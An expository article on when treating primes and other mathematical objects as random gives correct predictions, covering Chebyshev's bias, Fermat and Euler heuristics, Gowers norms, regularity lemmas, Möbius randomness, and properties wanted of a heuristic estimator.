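Every prime above 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by 3. The two remainders are equally common in the long run, so a simple random model treats each prime's remainder as a fair coin toss. Among the first million primes, remainder 1 occurs 499,829 times and remainder 2 occurs 500,170 times. The difference of 341 is unremarkable by itself, since a million fair tosses would typically give a difference of about 1,000. But the model doesn't explain why remainder 2 is ahead almost all the time. Remainder 1 first takes the lead at the prime 608,981,813,029.

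Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed the corresponding bias for division by 4 in 1853. Primes with remainder 3 usually outnumber those with remainder 1, because of the squares of primes. The formulas that relate primes to the zeros of L-functions also count prime powers, with each square counting as half a prime, and these combined totals have no systematic bias toward either remainder. The square of any odd prime leaves remainder 1, so the primes with remainder 1 must be slightly fewer to compensate.

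The expected difference is half the number of primes up to √x. The squares of primes other than 3 also leave remainder 1 on division by 3, so the same calculation predicts that remainder 2 leads by about 270 among the first million primes. The actual lead is 341.

*Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes* (Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan, 2016) cites a result by Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak on the remainders of primes divided by 3. They found that, among the primes up to x, remainder 2 is more common than remainder 1 for 99.9% of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their result assumes the generalized Riemann hypothesis and that the heights of the zeros satisfy no linear relations with whole-number coefficients. Both assumptions are still unproved. The second lets one treat the waves that the zeros contribute as independent, so this repair replaces one presumption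 of independence with another.

Squares also affect the total number of primes. Up to 10^18, the Cramér estimate is too high by about 22 million, which is close to half the number of primes up to the square root, 10^9 (about 25 million). Independent coin tosses would give the count a standard deviation of 157 million, so the real count varies much less than the model predicts. Brent's evidence against the model includes a 1920 result of Cramér's own, which shows, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the average squared error in the count of primes is smaller than his later model predicts. Adjusting the probabilities can't fix this while the tosses remain independent, unless most of the outcomes become nearly certain.

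### The last digits of consecutive primes

Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, almost equally often. If consecutive primes had independent last digits, each of the 16 possible pairs would occur about 6.25 million times among the first hundred million primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan counted them:

| Last digit of a prime | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
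| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

Each pair of repeated last digits occurs about 4.5 million times, more than 600 standard deviations below the independent estimate. Chebyshev's bias is far too small to explain this. It also slightly favours primes ending in 3 or 7, which should make the pairs 3, 3 and 7, 7 more common than 1, 1 and 9, 9, but they are rarer.

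After a prime ending in 1, the next number ending in 1 is ten further on, so the other final digits get a chance to appear first. This matters only when the gap between primes is below 10, and such gaps are too rare among large primes to account for the predicted bias against repeats.

Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan derive the bias against consecutive primes sharing a last digit from the k-tuples conjecture. Two primes share a last digit exactly when the distance between them is a multiple of 10. After allowing for the effects of 2 and 5, the Hardy–Littlewood constants for these distances add up to less than their average value would give. The shortfall grows with the logarithm of the typical gap, while other distances have no growing shortfall. The frequencies of the possible pairs of last digits should approach equality, but the main part of the bias shrinks only like ln ln x/ln x.

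The conjecture predicts that, up to 10^12, there are 8.63 billion pairs of consecutive primes that both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3. The actual number is 8.60 billion, whereas independence would give about 9.40 billion. At 10^100, repeated remainders should still be more than 1% rarer than independence predicts.

### Choosing what to condition on

The k-tuples conjecture explains the last-digit bias without any new adjustment, which is good evidence for conditioning on small primes. But mathematicians decide case by case which model to use, and the plain Cramér model remains in use. *Gilbreath's conjecture* (2026) applies a Cramér random model to a conjecture about repeatedly taking differences between neighbouring primes. Christiano and colleagues object that people usually judge informally whether such a model applies. They want an estimator to derive these models from simpler principles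 rather than take a long list of them as axioms.

Christiano and colleagues point out that an obvious way to formalize the repairs could justify any conclusion. It would let an argument prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property. Suppose someone wants to predict that there are no twin primes among the million integers after 10^100. The Cramér set contains about 19 twin pairs there on average, and the probability that it contains none is about 6 in a billion. Now consider sets that either contain no twin pairs in that range or match the primes exactly from 3 to one million.

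The primes have this property because they match themselves. A random set matches them that far with probability below 10^(−100,000), so almost every random set with the property has no twin pairs in the range. The conditioned model therefore predicts, with near certainty, that there are none. Replacing "no twin pairs" with "more than 50 twin pairs" in the property's definition leads to the opposite prediction, and the proof is equally valid.

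Conditioning on remainders after division by small primes has the same logical form. Mathematicians accept it because those remainders affect which integers can be prime, whereas the property above joins two unrelated statements. Nobody has yet turned that distinction into a rule an algorithm could apply.

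## How well does presumed independence predict other mathematical facts?

Presumed independence can also predict whether an equation has solutions. The standard example is Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is 3 or more. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1995, but a short calculation had already made the theorem look very likely for n above 3.

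### Fermat's equation

Fix a, and let b be at most a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies in the range from aⁿ to 2aⁿ, which holds aⁿ integers. Christiano and colleagues count two groups of integers in this range. There are a integers of the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b. There are also about (2^(1/n) − 1)a perfect nth powers. If the two groups are unrelated, the expected number of integers in both is the product of their sizes divided by aⁿ:

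a × (2^(1/n) − 1)a / aⁿ = (2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2)

For n = 4, the smallest a with a fourth power in its range is 6. The range from 6⁴ to 2 × 6⁴ contains 1,296 integers. Six of them have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and one, 7⁴, is a fourth power. The chance of a match is 6/1,296, or about 0.5%.

Adding up the chances for every a gives the expected number of solutions, which behaves like the sum of 1/a^(n−2). That sum is finite for n = 4 and above. For n = 3 it is the sum of 1/a, which grows without limit but very slowly. Treating different values of a as independent then gives the probability of at least one solution:

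| Exponent n | Estimated probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.14% |
| all n from 6 upwards, combined | 0.005% |

The estimates are right for n = 2, where 3² + 4² = 5² is a solution, and for every n ≥ 4, but wrong for n = 3.

### Revising the estimate for fourth powers

Christiano and colleagues work through four corrections to the figure of 2.8%:

| What someone notices | Effect | New estimate |
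|---|---|---|
| There is no solution with a = 6 | −0.5 points | 2.3% |
| Multiples of a solution are also solutions | × 0.61 | 1.4% |
| Sums and fourth powers both cluster at the low end of the range | × 1.18 | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave only two remainders on division by 5 | × 1.33 | 2.2% |

The first correction is a direct check. The only candidate is 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105, which isn't a fourth power.

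The second concerns the presumption that different values of a are independent. Doubling a, b and c in any solution gives another solution, so a = 12 has a solution in even numbers exactly when a = 6 has a solution. It is therefore enough to check pairs a and b with no common factor, which make up about 61% of all pairs.

The other two corrections concern the match between sums and fourth powers. When b is small, a⁴ + b⁴ is only slightly larger than a⁴, so the sums are concentrated at the bottom of the range. Fourth powers are also a little denser there, which makes a match more likely. Remainders on division by 5 also make a match more likely than it would be if all five were equally likely, because a fourth power leaves only 0 or 1, and a sum of two fourth powers leaves only 0, 1 or 2. Other divisors require similar adjustments, some upwards and some downwards.

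These corrections largely cancel. Checking more cases has a much bigger effect, because most of the probability comes from small numbers. Searching every a up to a limit A reduces the remaining probability to roughly 0.18/A, so searching up to 2,000 brings it below 0.01%.

That figure accounts only for chance, not for the possibility of an overlooked relationship. In an unpublished probabilistic estimate, the physicist Richard Feynman put the probability that Fermat's last theorem was false below 10^−200. The case of cubes shows that no such number can be taken at face value.

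### Why the estimate fails for cubes

For n = 3, the calculation predicts about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. If three were expected, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive.

The explanation is an algebraic identity. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³

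So any solution produces another whose numbers have about nine times as many digits. (If one of the cubes on the left is negative, moving it to the other side gives a solution in positive integers.) This alone shows only that solutions of different sizes are correlated. But a more careful analysis, which Christiano and colleagues mention without giving details, shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

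The estimate of 100% came from adding infinitely many small chances, one for each a. Since large solutions exist only if small ones do, nearly all these chances disappear, and the estimate drops to 0%. Mathematicians knew the identity centuries before Wiles's proof, and it is far easier to verify than the theorem, though not easy to discover.

In *Some Probabilistic Remarks on Fermat's Last Theorem*, Erdos and Ulam (1971) made the heuristic rigorous by replacing the nth powers with a random set of the same density. They proved that, with probability 1, the set contains finitely many solutions of x + y = z if n is above 3 and infinitely many if n is 3 or less. They noted that the actual cubes are among the exceptional sets, which together have probability 0. The theorem is correct, but applying it to the cubes gives the wrong answer because it doesn't establish whether a particular set is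 typical.

### Euler's conjecture and other equations

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for k ≥ 3, a kth power is never a sum of k − 1 positive kth powers. For k = 3 this is Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. For k = 4 the conjecture is that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers.

Erdos and Ulam also studied sums with more terms. Every case of Euler's conjecture falls exactly on the borderline in their result, where the expected number of solutions grows without limit but only logarithmically. The heuristic therefore predicts that the conjecture is false for every k, with very sparse counterexamples.

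It was right about k = 5, where 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, a counterexample found in the 1960s. It was also right about k = 4. Noam Elkies disproved that case in 1988, and Roger Frye found the smallest solution:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

Without any corrections, the heuristic predicts only a little over one solution with d up to 422,481, so the first one is unsurprisingly large. Someone who searched only small numbers would have concluded that Euler was right.

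However, this can hardly be called a prediction made in advance. In 1971, when k = 4 was still open, Erdos and Ulam wrote, without relying on their own random model, that for every k ≥ 3 there might be only finitely many kth powers that are sums of k − 1 or fewer kth powers.

Identities make other predictions fail too. Pomerance (2016), in *Why the ABC conjecture*, applies the same reasoning to all powers with exponent 4 or more at once. This reasoning predicts that a^u + b^v = c^w has finitely many solutions, but the identity 2^k + 2^k = 2^(k+1) gives infinitely many. Requiring a, b and c to have no common factor removes this family.

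The ABC conjecture itself has a similar justification. Write rad(m) for the product of the different primes that divide m, so rad(72) = 2 × 3 = 6. The conjecture says that, for any ε above 0, only finitely many triples a + b = c without common factors have rad(abc) below c^(1−ε). A heuristic count of such triples gives a finite total. The same count for four numbers that add up to zero predicts an analogous limit, but Pomerance points to the identity

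(x − 1)⁵ + 10(x² + 1)² − 8 = (x + 1)⁵

If x + 1 is a power of 11, the right-hand side contributes only the prime 11 to the radical, no matter how large that side is. The radical of all four terms then grows only like the 0.6th power of the largest term, so the predicted limit fails infinitely often. Andrew Granville conjectured that every infinite family of exceptions comes from a polynomial identity of this kind. If he is right, an estimator would need arguments that supply those identities, but could safely presume independence otherwise.

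### An input that hashes to zero

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. Does any 256-bit input produce an output of all zeros? Christiano and colleagues estimate the probability by following the calculation bit by bit. If the inputs to each operation are independent, almost every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is every output bit. If the output bits are independent of one another, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2^−256. There are 2^256 inputs, so treating them as independent as well gives

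1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

Small revisions to the estimate are easy. Running SHA-256 on one input and getting a nonzero output rules out one of the 2^256 chances and lowers the estimate by on the order of 2^−256. Lowering it by 2^−128 this way would take around 2^128 runs, far more than any computer could do. Christiano and colleagues say that an argument that revised the estimate by that much would be a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes.

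Such an argument would have to reveal structure in the function. For example, a proof that different 256-bit inputs always give different outputs would raise the estimate to 100%, because every possible output would then occur, while a proof that one output bit is always 1 would lower it to 0%. Nobody can check the 63% without such a discovery, so it can't count towards the heuristic's track record.

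### How often is the heuristic right?

To gauge roughly how widely such arguments apply, Christiano and colleagues sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, and thought an expert in number theory could do so for more than 90%. The Cramér model would justify about 30%, and the method used for Fermat's equation about 6%.

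They warn against taking these figures too seriously. They judged their own arguments, without a formal definition to limit their bias, and did not measure how often equally convincing arguments could support false conclusions. Because the problems were unsolved, the figures show only how often an argument is available. Mathematicians also often conjecture something because a heuristic supports it, so a list of conjectures will contain many that heuristics support.

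Solved problems provide better evidence, and an unusual number were solved in 2026. The most important for this purpose is the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with internal Claude models. The hypothesis has a well-known heuristic justification, which assigns each integer a value. The value is +1 if the integer is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if the square of a prime divides it. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the sum of these values up to N grows no faster than N^(1/2+ε), for any ε above 0. If the nonzero values were independent coin tosses, their sum would be about that size.

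Before October 2026 nobody had proved such a bound with any fixed exponent below 1. An OpenAI model then proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which lowers the exponent to about 7/8 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The heuristic had given the right exponent, even though the signs are not independent (the value for 6 is the product of the values for 2 and 3).

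An older conjecture about the same sum is a more demanding test of the heuristic. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that the sum's absolute value never exceeds √N for N above 1. Every computed value agreed with him, but a sum of coin tosses would exceed that limit infinitely often. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985, as the heuristic predicted and contrary to what the numerical evidence suggested.

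Counting how many conjectures turned out to be false is less informative. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and Leech and colleagues report that counterexamples settled 78 of them, or 21%. That percentage isn't the heuristic's error rate, because a counterexample can confirm a heuristic, as it did for Euler's conjecture, and many of the problems have no independence estimate to test.

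Two famous conjectures that AI overturned earlier in the year illustrate the second difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list both:

- The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It asks about the best possible arrangement, and presumed independence describes typical arrangements.
- The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map changes volumes locally, is a nonzero constant. For the determinant to be constant, a large number of coefficients must cancel. Treating the cancellations as independent would suggest that such maps hardly exist, but simple constructions produce endless examples. The estimate fails before it reaches the question of inverses.

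The solved problems are also a biased sample. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the 372 are the ones its methods could solve. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about AI mathematics: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They respond by using a fixed list of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and giving every model the same budget for each. The best of five models solved two of them (3%). A similar list could test presumed independence if someone recorded a heuristic estimate for each conjecture before anyone settled it.

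## When does a deterministic object behave as if it were random?

A heuristic count of solutions goes wrong when an unnoticed identity connects the variables. For some kinds of count, mathematicians have worked out which connections can cause this and how to test for them. In *The dichotomy between structure and randomness, arithmetic progressions, and the primes*, Tao traces this work to one idea. An object such as a set of integers splits into a structured part, which has a simple description, and a pseudorandom part, which has almost no correlation with anything structured. Many versions also need a small error term. One then calculates the structured part's contribution and presumes independence only for the pseudorandom part.

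### Three-term progressions

Let N be a large prime, and let A contain a proportion α of the integers from 0 to N − 1. Arithmetic is modulo N, so 0 follows N − 1. A three-term progression consists of x, x + d and x + 2d, and there are N² ways to choose x and d. If each term belonged to A independently with probability α, A would contain about α³N² progressions, or 0.001N² when α = 0.1.

A random set comes close to this count, but the interval from 0 to 0.1N contains about 0.005N² three-term progressions, five times as many. There are 0.01N² ways to choose the outer two terms from the interval. If both are even or both are odd, the middle term lies halfway between them and is also in the interval. Otherwise, halving their sum modulo N gives a point on the opposite side of the clock, outside the interval. So half of the choices give a progression in the interval.

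Fourier coefficients detect this structure. For each r, the coefficient Â(r) is the sum of e^(−2πirx/N) over the elements x of A, divided by N. It is large when multiplying the elements of A by r leaves them bunched together on the clock. The exact number of progressions is

N² × (sum over all r of Â(r)²Â(−2r))

The term for r = 0 is α³, the prediction from independence, so the other terms make up the error. The squared absolute values of the coefficients add up to α, so if no coefficient apart from Â(0) is larger than η in absolute value, the error is at most ηαN².

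For the interval, Â(1) is 0.098, and no set of density 0.1 can have a coefficient above 0.1. For a random set of that density modulo a prime near one million, the largest coefficient is typically about 0.001. The error is then at most 0.0001N², so the presumption of independence is accurate to within 10%.

### A set that passes the Fourier test

Now let A be the set of x for which x²/N has a fractional part below 0.1. About a tenth of all x are in A, and every Fourier coefficient except Â(0) tends to zero as N grows. The number of three-term progressions in A is therefore close to 0.001N². If the terms of a four-term progression were in A independently of one another, A would contain about 0.0001N² such progressions, but it contains about three times as many.

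The reason is an identity that holds for all x and d:

x² − 3(x + d)² + 3(x + 2d)² − (x + 3d)² = 0

Suppose the first three terms are in A, and let a, b and c be the fractional parts of their squares divided by N. The fractional part for the fourth term must equal a − 3b + 3c, up to a whole number. Since a, b and c are all below 0.1, this combination lies between −0.3 and 0.4. It falls between 0 and 0.1 with probability 8/27, or about 30%, compared with 10% if the terms were independent.

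| Set of density 0.1 | Largest Fourier coefficient apart from Â(0) | Three-term progressions | Four-term progressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Near 0 | 0.001N² | 0.0001N² |
| Interval | 0.098 | 0.005N² | 0.0033N² |
| x²/N has fractional part below 0.1 | Near 0 | 0.001N² | 0.0003N² |

So whether a set counts as random depends on the question. This one is random enough for counting three-term progressions, but not for four.

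### Gowers norms

Timothy Gowers introduced a stronger series of tests around 2000. Write f(x) for the difference between A and its density, so that f(x) is 1 − α when x is in A and −α when it isn't. The U² norm of f is the fourth root of the average, over all x, h and k, of

f(x) f(x + h) f(x + k) f(x + h + k)

These four points form a parallelogram. The U³ norm adds a third shift, so it uses the eight corners of a cube and an eighth root instead of a fourth. Each later norm doubles the number of corners.

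The U² norm is small exactly when all the Fourier coefficients are small. The quadratic set has a small U² norm because the values of x²/N at three corners of a parallelogram do not determine the fourth. On a cube, seven values determine the eighth, so the U³ norm is large.

For four-term progressions, substituting α + f for each of the four membership conditions and multiplying out gives sixteen terms. One is α⁴, the independent prediction, and the other fifteen each contain f at least once. Gowers proved that the average of any such term is at most the U³ norm of f. The count predicted by the presumption of independence is therefore off by at most 15N² times that norm. For progressions of length k, the corresponding norm is U^(k−1).

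A function with a large Gowers norm has some structure, and the inverse theorem identifies what kind. Ben Green, Tao and Tamar Ziegler proved the theorem for every Gowers norm in 2012. If a bounded function has norm at least δ, it correlates with a nilsequence of limited complexity, and the correlation is at least some positive amount that depends only on δ and the norm used. Nilsequences generalise the position of a point that moves around a circle in equal steps. They include waves whose phase is a quadratic in x, and stranger examples whose phases involve rounding. The default estimate for these counts can therefore be badly wrong only if the function correlates with a nilsequence.

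### Extracting the structure

To split a set into its two parts, one can use an energy-increment argument. It needs a family of test sets and a threshold ε:

1. Start with a single cell containing all N integers. Let g, the structured part, equal the density of A in each cell, which at this stage is α everywhere.
2. Look for a test set S on which A and g disagree, meaning that the number of elements of A in S differs from the sum of g over S by more than εN. If there is none, stop.
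3. Otherwise, cut every cell into the part inside S and the part outside it, recompute the densities and return to step 2.

Each cut raises the "energy", which is the average of g², by at least ε². The energy starts at α² and can't exceed α, so the procedure must stop after at most (α − α²)/ε² cuts. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 900 cuts.

Apply this to the interval from 0 to 0.1N. Let the test sets be the arcs produced by repeatedly halving the clock, set ε = 0.02, and try the larger arcs first. The last column gives the number of three-term progressions expected if A were a random set with density g:

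| Smallest arc used | Density of A within it | Energy | Estimated progressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clock | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001N² |
| First half | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.001N² |
| First quarter | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.002N² |
| First eighth | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.004N² |

The procedure stops there because no remaining arc gives a disagreement above 0.02N. The estimate has moved most of the way to the true 0.005N². At each stage, the procedure presumes independence only after accounting for the structure found so far, which is again Tao's "advanced heuristic".

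In this basic version, each cut can double the number of cells, so the structured part may have up to 2^900 cells while the remainder is random only to within 0.01. Many counting arguments need that tolerance to be much smaller than 1 divided by the number of cells. To get this, one runs the procedure repeatedly, choosing a smaller ε each time based on the number of cells so far. The energy is bounded, so eventually a run barely increases it, and that run's change to g becomes the small error term. *An arithmetic regularity lemma, associated counting lemma, and applications* (Green and Tao, 2010) proves a decomposition of this kind with nilsequences as the structure.

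### Graphs

The best-known example of such a decomposition comes from Endre Szemerédi's regularity lemma, from the 1970s, which applies to every large graph (a set of points with links between some pairs of them). For any ε > 0, the points can be divided into at most M nearly equal groups, where M depends on ε but not on the graph, so that all but a proportion ε of the pairs of groups are regular. A pair is regular if the density of links between any two reasonably large subsets, one from each group, is within ε of the density between the whole groups.

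The links between the two groups in a regular pair behave like coin tosses for many purposes. Suppose every two of three groups form a regular pair, and the link densities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The product of the densities, 0.06, is an estimate of the proportion of triples with one point from each group that are triangles. The true proportion is close to this when ε is small.

However, M can be enormous. Szemerédi's proof bounds it by a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows as a power of 1/ε, and Gowers showed in 1997 that some graphs require towers of this kind. A weaker lemma by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan needs only about 2^(1/ε²) groups, which is enough for counting triangles in the whole graph.

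### Progressions of primes

Szemerédi also proved that every set of integers with positive density contains arithmetic progressions of every finite length. In the decomposition, the pseudorandom part hardly affects the number of progressions, and the structured part g is enough to produce them. g nearly repeats under many shifts d, so if it is large at x, it is also large at x + d, x + 2d and so on.

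The theorem doesn't apply directly to the primes, because their density tends to zero. Green and Tao nevertheless proved in 2004 that the primes contain arbitrarily long progressions. Tao remarks that the proof needs surprisingly little analytic number theory. It has four main steps:

- **Removing the bias from small primes.** Instead of the primes themselves, consider those n for which 30n + 1 is prime. None of these numbers is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so those primes no longer cause correlations. Green and Tao use the product of all primes up to a slowly growing limit in place of 30.
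- **Finding a random-looking container.** The remaining primes make up a positive proportion of a larger set of "almost primes", which have no small prime factors. (The proof uses a smooth weighting in place of a set.) Sieve methods can show that the almost primes are pseudorandom, even though they can't isolate the primes.
- **Replacing the primes with a dense model.** By the dense model theorem, if a set makes up a proportion δ of a sufficiently pseudorandom container, then some function with values between 0 and 1 and average δ is nearly indistinguishable from it, after rescaling, by the relevant tests. The container can be as sparse as the almost primes.
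- **Transferring the progressions.** Szemerédi's theorem guarantees many progressions in the model. The tests are strong enough that the primes must have nearly the same number, after rescaling.

This proves that progressions exist, but not how many there are. Green, Tao and Ziegler later obtained the exact asymptotic count by showing that, with the small-prime bias removed, the Gowers norms of the primes tend to zero. For example, the number of four-term progressions of primes up to N is asymptotically 0.476 × N²/(ln N)⁴. Adding up the k-tuples conjecture's estimates over every common difference d gives the same number. So presuming independence, with a correction for small primes, provably gives the right count on average over d, though nobody has proved that it does for any single d.

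### Random to whom?

Computer scientists define pseudorandomness by the resources available to an observer. A program that expands a 256-bit key into a million bits can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. An observer with unlimited time could recognise the program's output by trying every key, but cryptographers believe that no efficient test can distinguish a well-designed program's output from random bits.

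In 2009 Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a decomposition theorem. Let g be any function with values between 0 and 1, however hard to compute, and choose a family of tests and a threshold ε. Then there is a function h, also with values between 0 and 1, such that the average of t(x)(g(x) − h(x)) over x is at most ε in absolute value for every test t in the family. Computing h requires only on the order of 1/ε² of the tests and some simple arithmetic.

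One can build h in small steps, starting from h = 0. Whenever a test has a correlation with g − h larger than ε in magnitude, one adds a small multiple of that test to h, or subtracts it if the correlation is negative, and then resets any value below 0 or above 1 to the nearer limit. Adding tests avoids the exponential number of cells that cutting produces. For ε = 0.01, h would combine on the order of 10,000 tests, rather than 2^10,000 cells.

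The random models of the primes fit this description. Let g(n) be 1 if n is prime and 0 otherwise. If the tests only count primes in long intervals, the Cramér model's h(n) = 1/ln n is good enough. If they also check remainders on division by small primes, h has to come from a sieved model like Granville's. But if the family includes an efficient test for whether n is prime, h must reproduce the primes almost exactly. Such tests exist, so the primes are not pseudorandom against the family of all efficient tests.

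### Möbius randomness

The Möbius function μ(n), which takes the values +1, −1 and 0, is used in the coin-toss argument for the Riemann hypothesis. About 61% of its values are nonzero. If their signs were independent coin tosses, the sum of μ(n) for n up to 10^12 would typically be about 780,000 in size, but the actual sum is 62,366.

Lichtman (2026) explains in *Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture* that the prime number theorem is equivalent to the sum up to N being negligible compared with N. The Riemann hypothesis implies the much stronger bound N^(1/2+ε), under which the sum grows no faster than a random walk, apart from factors smaller than any power of N.

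Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as a 17-million-line library for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof are correct, and confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. In Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent checker accepts all 1.47 million declarations of the exported proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

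Sutherland notes that the proof also covers all Dirichlet L-functions. The sum of μ(n) over any fixed arithmetic progression therefore obeys the same bound.

People don't yet understand the argument. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a proof that exists only in Lean and expects it to take some time to digest. Based on very early analysis, the proof seems to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory with symmetry.

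The theorem does not determine the smaller factors. A random walk of N steps occasionally reaches about √(2N ln ln N), which is far below N^(1/2+ε) for large N. Steve Gonek has conjectured that the Möbius sums stay slightly smaller than even √(2N ln ln N).

The theorem also doesn't show that the signs are independent of one another. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and writes each result, as +1 or −1, twice in a row. Sums over this sequence, or along any fixed arithmetic progression in it, are about as large as a random walk's. But neighbouring terms agree three quarters of the time, so their product averages ½ instead of the 0 expected for independent signs.

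### The Chowla and Sarnak conjectures

Sarvadaman Chowla's conjecture, from 1965, rules out correlations of this kind. For any distinct shifts h₁, …, h_k, it states that the average of

μ(n + h₁) μ(n + h₂) … μ(n + h_k)

over n up to X tends to 0 as X grows. For k = 1 this is the prime number theorem. Lichtman compares the conjecture to the Hardy–Littlewood k-tuples conjecture, with signs in place of primes.

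Progress on pairs came first for a weighted average, in which each n has weight 1/n. Numbers between 1,000 and 10,000 then get about as much total weight as those between 10,000 and 100,000. Tao proved this version for k = 2 in 2015, in *The logarithmically averaged Chowla and Elliott conjectures for two-point correlations*. Tao and Joni Teräväinen then proved it for every odd k, but it remains open for even k ≥ 4. The weighted conjecture for all k is equivalent to the claim that a close relative of μ has small Gowers norms on almost all short intervals.

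In September 2026 OpenAI proved the k = 2 case without the weights. Wang and Yi (2026) use this result in *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture* to prove the two-point case of a more general conjecture. The ordinary conjecture is still open for every k ≥ 3.

Even for pairs, the proven bounds are far from what coin tosses would give. OpenAI's bound on the sum of μ(n)μ(n + 1) up to X is a constant times X/(ln X)^c, and Lichtman puts c at about 0.00001 after optimising the method. If the constant were 1, this bound would be 0.004% better than the trivial bound of X at X = 10^18. Lichtman also proves a bound of this form for any c below 1, which with the same constant would be better than the trivial bound by a factor of up to about 41. Independent signs would make the sum smaller than X by a factor of more than a billion.

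Lichtman also bounds the sum of μ(p + 2) over primes p, improving on an October 2026 result by Lü, Wang and Wu. Among primes p for which no square greater than 1 divides p + 2, in the long run p + 2 has an even number of prime factors as often as an odd number. This doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture, because an odd number of prime factors could be three or five rather than one.

Peter Sarnak proposed a different test of whether μ behaves randomly. He conjectured that the average of μ(n)aₙ tends to 0 for every bounded deterministic sequence aₙ. A sequence is deterministic in this sense if a system with zero entropy generates it. In such a system, the number of distinguishable stretches of length m grows more slowly than any exponential in m. Examples include periodic sequences and the positions of a point moving around a circle in equal steps.

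Some such restriction is necessary because if aₙ could be μ(n) itself, the average would be 0.61. *Operator ergodic theorems with Möbius "weights"* (2026) explains that any counterexample to Sarnak's conjecture would also disprove Chowla's. Jianya Liu and Sarnak proved the conjecture for zero-entropy affine linear maps on compact abelian groups, of which steps around a circle are the simplest example. *Möbius disjointness conjecture for Affine linear flow in short intervals* (2026) extends their work to sums over short ranges of n. The general conjecture remains open.

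### What a heuristic estimator could take from this

For counts of progressions and similar patterns, these theorems provide a test for when an estimator can safely presume independence. A proof that the right Gowers norm is small would be an argument that the independent estimate is accurate to within an explicit error bound. If the norm is large, the inverse theorem narrows down what the estimator should condition on.

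The decomposition also helps with the problem of conditioning a random model on a cleverly chosen property. In Christiano and colleagues' twin-prime example, the property applied to a whole set. The tests used here assign a value to each integer, and one adjusts the model only where a test and the actual set differ on average. This procedure cannot express the property, but someone still has to choose the family of tests.

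Mathematicians choose the tests separately for each kind of quantity. Gowers norms suit linear patterns, and regular pairs suit triangles in graphs. Neither shows which tests matter for an arbitrary formula or circuit. For rare events, tests based on averages may not help. For example, whether some 256-bit input to SHA-256 gives an all-zero output can depend on just one of the 2^256 inputs, and changing the output for that input would alter any average undetectably.

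An estimator also has to give an answer before anyone has proved that an object is pseudorandom. For three-point Möbius correlations, it would presumably estimate an average of 0 now, while the theory gives no estimate until there is a proof. The decomposition theorems guarantee that a structured part exists, but finding it requires measuring correlations over the whole object. For a circuit with hundreds of input bits, this is feasible only by sampling, which is the inductive method a deductive estimator is supposed to avoid. The theorems don't provide a rule for extracting the same structure from whatever arguments the estimator is given.

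## Which properties should an estimator have?

Before anyone finds a rule for combining arguments, it is possible to say what an acceptable rule would have to do. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that they want a heuristic estimator to have, for any quantities X and Y and any set of arguments Π:

- Constants: G(c | Π) = c for every constant c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π) for all constants a and b.
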